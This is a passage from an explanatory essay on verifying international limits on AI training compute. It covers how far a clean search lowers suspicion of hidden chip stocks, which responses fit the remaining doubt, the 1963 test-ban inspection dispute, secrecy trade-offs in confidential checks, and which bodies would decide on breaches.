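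If 20 of 100 countries have a hidden stock of chips, a search with an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden stock exposes 16 of them. Inspectors find nothing in the other 84 countries, but four of these, or about 5 percent, are hiding chips. If the search has only a 50 percent chance, it exposes ten, and ten of the remaining 90, or about 11 percent, are hiding chips. Against a state that hides its sites well, the chance might be as low as the 19 percent in the earlier example of combined search methods. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that the state is hiding chips only from 20 to 17 percent.

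A single figure for $d$ also obscures the effect of site size. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of having one large hidden site, a 10 percent chance of having one small one, and otherwise has none. The search would find 95 percent of large sites and 10 percent of small ones. After a clean search, the chance of a large site is about 0.6 percent, but the chance of a small one is still about 10 percent. Inspectors should therefore report results separately for each size.

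Inspectors also need to avoid overestimating $d$. Scher and Thiergart point out that about 500 existing data centres have more than 10 megawatts of power capacity, so a violator could put chips in some of those without building anything.

### Why the parties may still disagree

The parties can accept the same search results and still reach different conclusions, because they started with different suspicions:

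| Chance of a hidden stock before the search | After a clean search with an 80% chance of success | After a clean search with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 60% | 23% | 43% |

A search that finds nothing multiplies each party's odds that something is hidden by the same factor, $1-d$, where $d$ is the chance that the search would find it if it were there. The most suspicious party in the table starts with odds about 28 times those of the most trusting party, and that ratio stays the same after the search. Lowering the most suspicious party's probability to 5 percent would require $d$ to be 96.5 percent.

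Scher and colleagues expect each of the two main powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this could undermine an agreement that relied on voluntary declarations. Evidence about smuggling won't settle whether either power is right. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate, which covers a longer period and is in H100-equivalents, was 660,000. A reasonable analyst could start from a low or a high figure, and neither estimate shows whether the owners would hide those chips from inspectors.

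These differences affect what each party wants to do. Let $p$ be the chance of a hidden stock after the search, $B$ the harm that a response would prevent if the stock exists, and $K$ the cost of the response if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile if

$$pB > (1-p)K$$

For the search with an 80 percent chance of success, $B$ has to be more than 20 times $K$ for a party that started at 20 percent, but only a little over three times $K$ for a party that started at 60 percent. An honest government also knows that it has hidden nothing, so it may see the other side's demands as bad faith. This is a good reason to negotiate the responses before the search, when neither side knows which of them will have to explain a gap.

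### Choosing a response to the remaining doubt

The easiest response is to accept a stated margin, for example by recording that inspectors can't rule out 800 hidden H100s. This does almost no harm if the suspicion is false. Whether it is acceptable depends on what 800 chips could do. Harack and colleagues note that states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they first wanted a way to verify compliance. If governments expect advanced AI to decide who dominates the world, they will probably accept only a small margin.

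The parties could also lower the permitted compute to allow for hidden chips. Suppose they consider 10^26 FLOP dangerous. The 800 chips could secretly add about 10^25 FLOP in a year to a model that the developer had trained legally, so a cap of 9 × 10^25 would leave room for this. If those chips don't exist, the developer loses 10 percent of its compute per run. With training methods becoming three times as efficient each year, it would make up the loss in about five weeks. But the reduction covers only one year of hidden work, and it doesn't help against larger stocks. Eight thousand hidden chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year without any legal training. A state that expects its cap to be lowered because its rival suspects it of hiding chips also has more reason to hide some.

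Inspectors could also continue reinforced inspection for a fixed period. If the first search leaves an 11 percent chance of a hidden stock and further inspections have an independent 5 percent chance of finding it each month, three years without a find would reduce the chance to about 2 percent. Over the same period, about 45 percent of the hidden chips would fail if chips last five years on average. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors fully control the supply of new chips, they only have to search for the stock that existed at the start, so the search need not go on forever. The period should end automatically unless new evidence appears, since otherwise an honest party would face extra visits and lose secrets indefinitely. A cheat could wait until the period ended, but its chips would age. A retained model would still work, though better models might overtake it.

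Raising the cap in stages gives the inspected party more reason to cooperate. The cap might be 10^25 FLOP in the first year, 3 × 10^25 in the second and 10^26 after that, provided the party reaches a milestone before each increase. Each milestone should be something an honest party can do, such as opening a building or handing over purchase records. If the party must instead prove that it has no hidden chips, it can never meet the condition and the first cap becomes permanent. That would do considerable harm to a party suspected wrongly, since a cap ten times lower is equivalent to losing about two years of efficiency gains.

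Scher and colleagues describe a staged agreement that begins with transparency and adds restrictions as governments become willing to accept them. Such an agreement could start sooner and improve the baseline before a cap applies, but developers could train large models in the meantime.

The most drastic response is to suspend the agreement. A government might do this if it thinks a rival's secret project will soon succeed and that obeying the limits would leave it behind. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the suspicion is false, suspension destroys a working agreement and probably ends the inspections that could have corrected the mistake. Suspension may be wrong even if the suspicion is true. The covert project in *AI 2040* would have only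 a small fraction of the leading developers' compute, so suspending the agreement would replace one slow project with several much faster ones.

For most gaps that inspectors can't close, a stated margin and a few years of reinforced inspection look better than the alternatives. Lower or staged limits are more appropriate when the unexplained stock is large enough to matter within a year. Governments should save suspension for strong evidence of a project that could overtake everyone else, and a search that finds nothing can't provide that evidence.

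### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year on its territory to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unclear signals. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

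Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the security website War on the Rocks, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. His view fits a simple calculation. If seismographs had recorded 50 doubtful tremors in a year and one had been a test, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 6 percent chance of visiting its site with three inspections and a 14 percent chance with seven. They could have improved these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but seven inspections would still have left considerable doubt.

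Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Neither country would have to cap its training, but each would declare in advance any run above a certain size on chips covered by the agreement, and let the other side monitor it. This is meant to warn each side of what the other is building. Such an agreement could work without accurate figures for past runs, so a poor baseline would do less damage than under a cumulative cap, though hidden chips would still be a problem. Daley also accepts that a country would have little reason to join if it expected even a temporary lead to give it lasting dominance.

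He mainly argues that seeking more assurance can expose more secrets. Routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable a country's computing equipment is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians on the other side can then cite that doubt to demand more access. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

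Opponents of an agreement can also exaggerate real doubts. During the nuclear test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they tended to assume the conditions most favorable to cheating. People could argue about power meters in the same way, because the amount of hidden work a meter can rule out depends heavily on the assumptions. To make such disputes harder to exploit, Daley recommends joint tests in which the parties agree beforehand what kind of cheating to look for, have independent teams repeat the work, and publish the range of uncertainty.

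### Whether confidential checks avoid the problem

Several proposals try to give inspectors an answer without revealing the secrets behind it. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked data centre that would take in secret code and data and release only the agreed result. Baker and colleagues suggest a test could report just yes or no. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

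Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. One answer a day for a whole site is 365 bits a year, which can't reveal much. But if 1,000 groups of chips each give an answer every minute, the total is about 530 million bits a year, or 66 megabytes. The answers would usually be predictable and contain far less useful information than that, but someone might still learn a lot from their pattern. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. Daley is therefore right that designers should test what a rival could learn by combining repeated answers with other information.

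Mathematical proofs have limits too. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results showing that some computations are hard to check quickly even when nothing has to stay secret. Its examples include drug design and medical assessments, so it offers little direct evidence about training caps. Daley mentions research that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that research doesn't show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and discusses how the two countries could develop ones they both trust.

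The trade-off is real, but its severity depends on the check. Inspectors learn hardly any secrets from a meter showing that a building is switched off, or from a trusted computer that reports only unmatched serial numbers, but they may learn a lot from detailed training records. Confidential tests could eventually make those records safer to use at declared sites. To find undeclared sites, inspectors still have to enter buildings or use intelligence, which can expose secrets unrelated to AI. Daley's warning is therefore strongest for problems like an incomplete baseline.

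### Who decides

In Daley's imagined agreement, the two countries' joint technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with the inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what should follow, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. The secretariat would need to discover a training run quickly, because it can't give any warning once the developer has finished and copied the model.

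Scher and colleagues leave decisions to an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, with a technical body below it. They want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly, but with only two, either could presumably block a finding against itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions approval by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. Such a judge could rule on requests to enter undeclared buildings, since neither the inspectors nor the suspect should have the final word.

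The secretariat should report how many chips remain unexplained, what size of site its search could have found, and which explanations the evidence supports. It can't decide how much risk a government should accept. If it announces only that a country has passed or failed, it makes that political choice anyway and hides the uncertainty. The parties should decide on penalties. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the verification equipment.

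A domestic regulator can investigate a company, decide the case and impose penalties, subject to appeal in court. It needs a legal basis for this, which the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September doesn't provide. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment points out that the accord says what companies "should" do but doesn't compel them to do it. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A regulator could apply the same standard to a training cap and count missing records against the company.

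Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services for the public. But The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that the rules give no independent evaluator continuing access during development, and that the American plan for such evaluators is still a proposal. Even with that access, a rival government would be unlikely to trust the other side's regulator. The two governments have so far avoided the question. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but that neither explained how this would work in practice.
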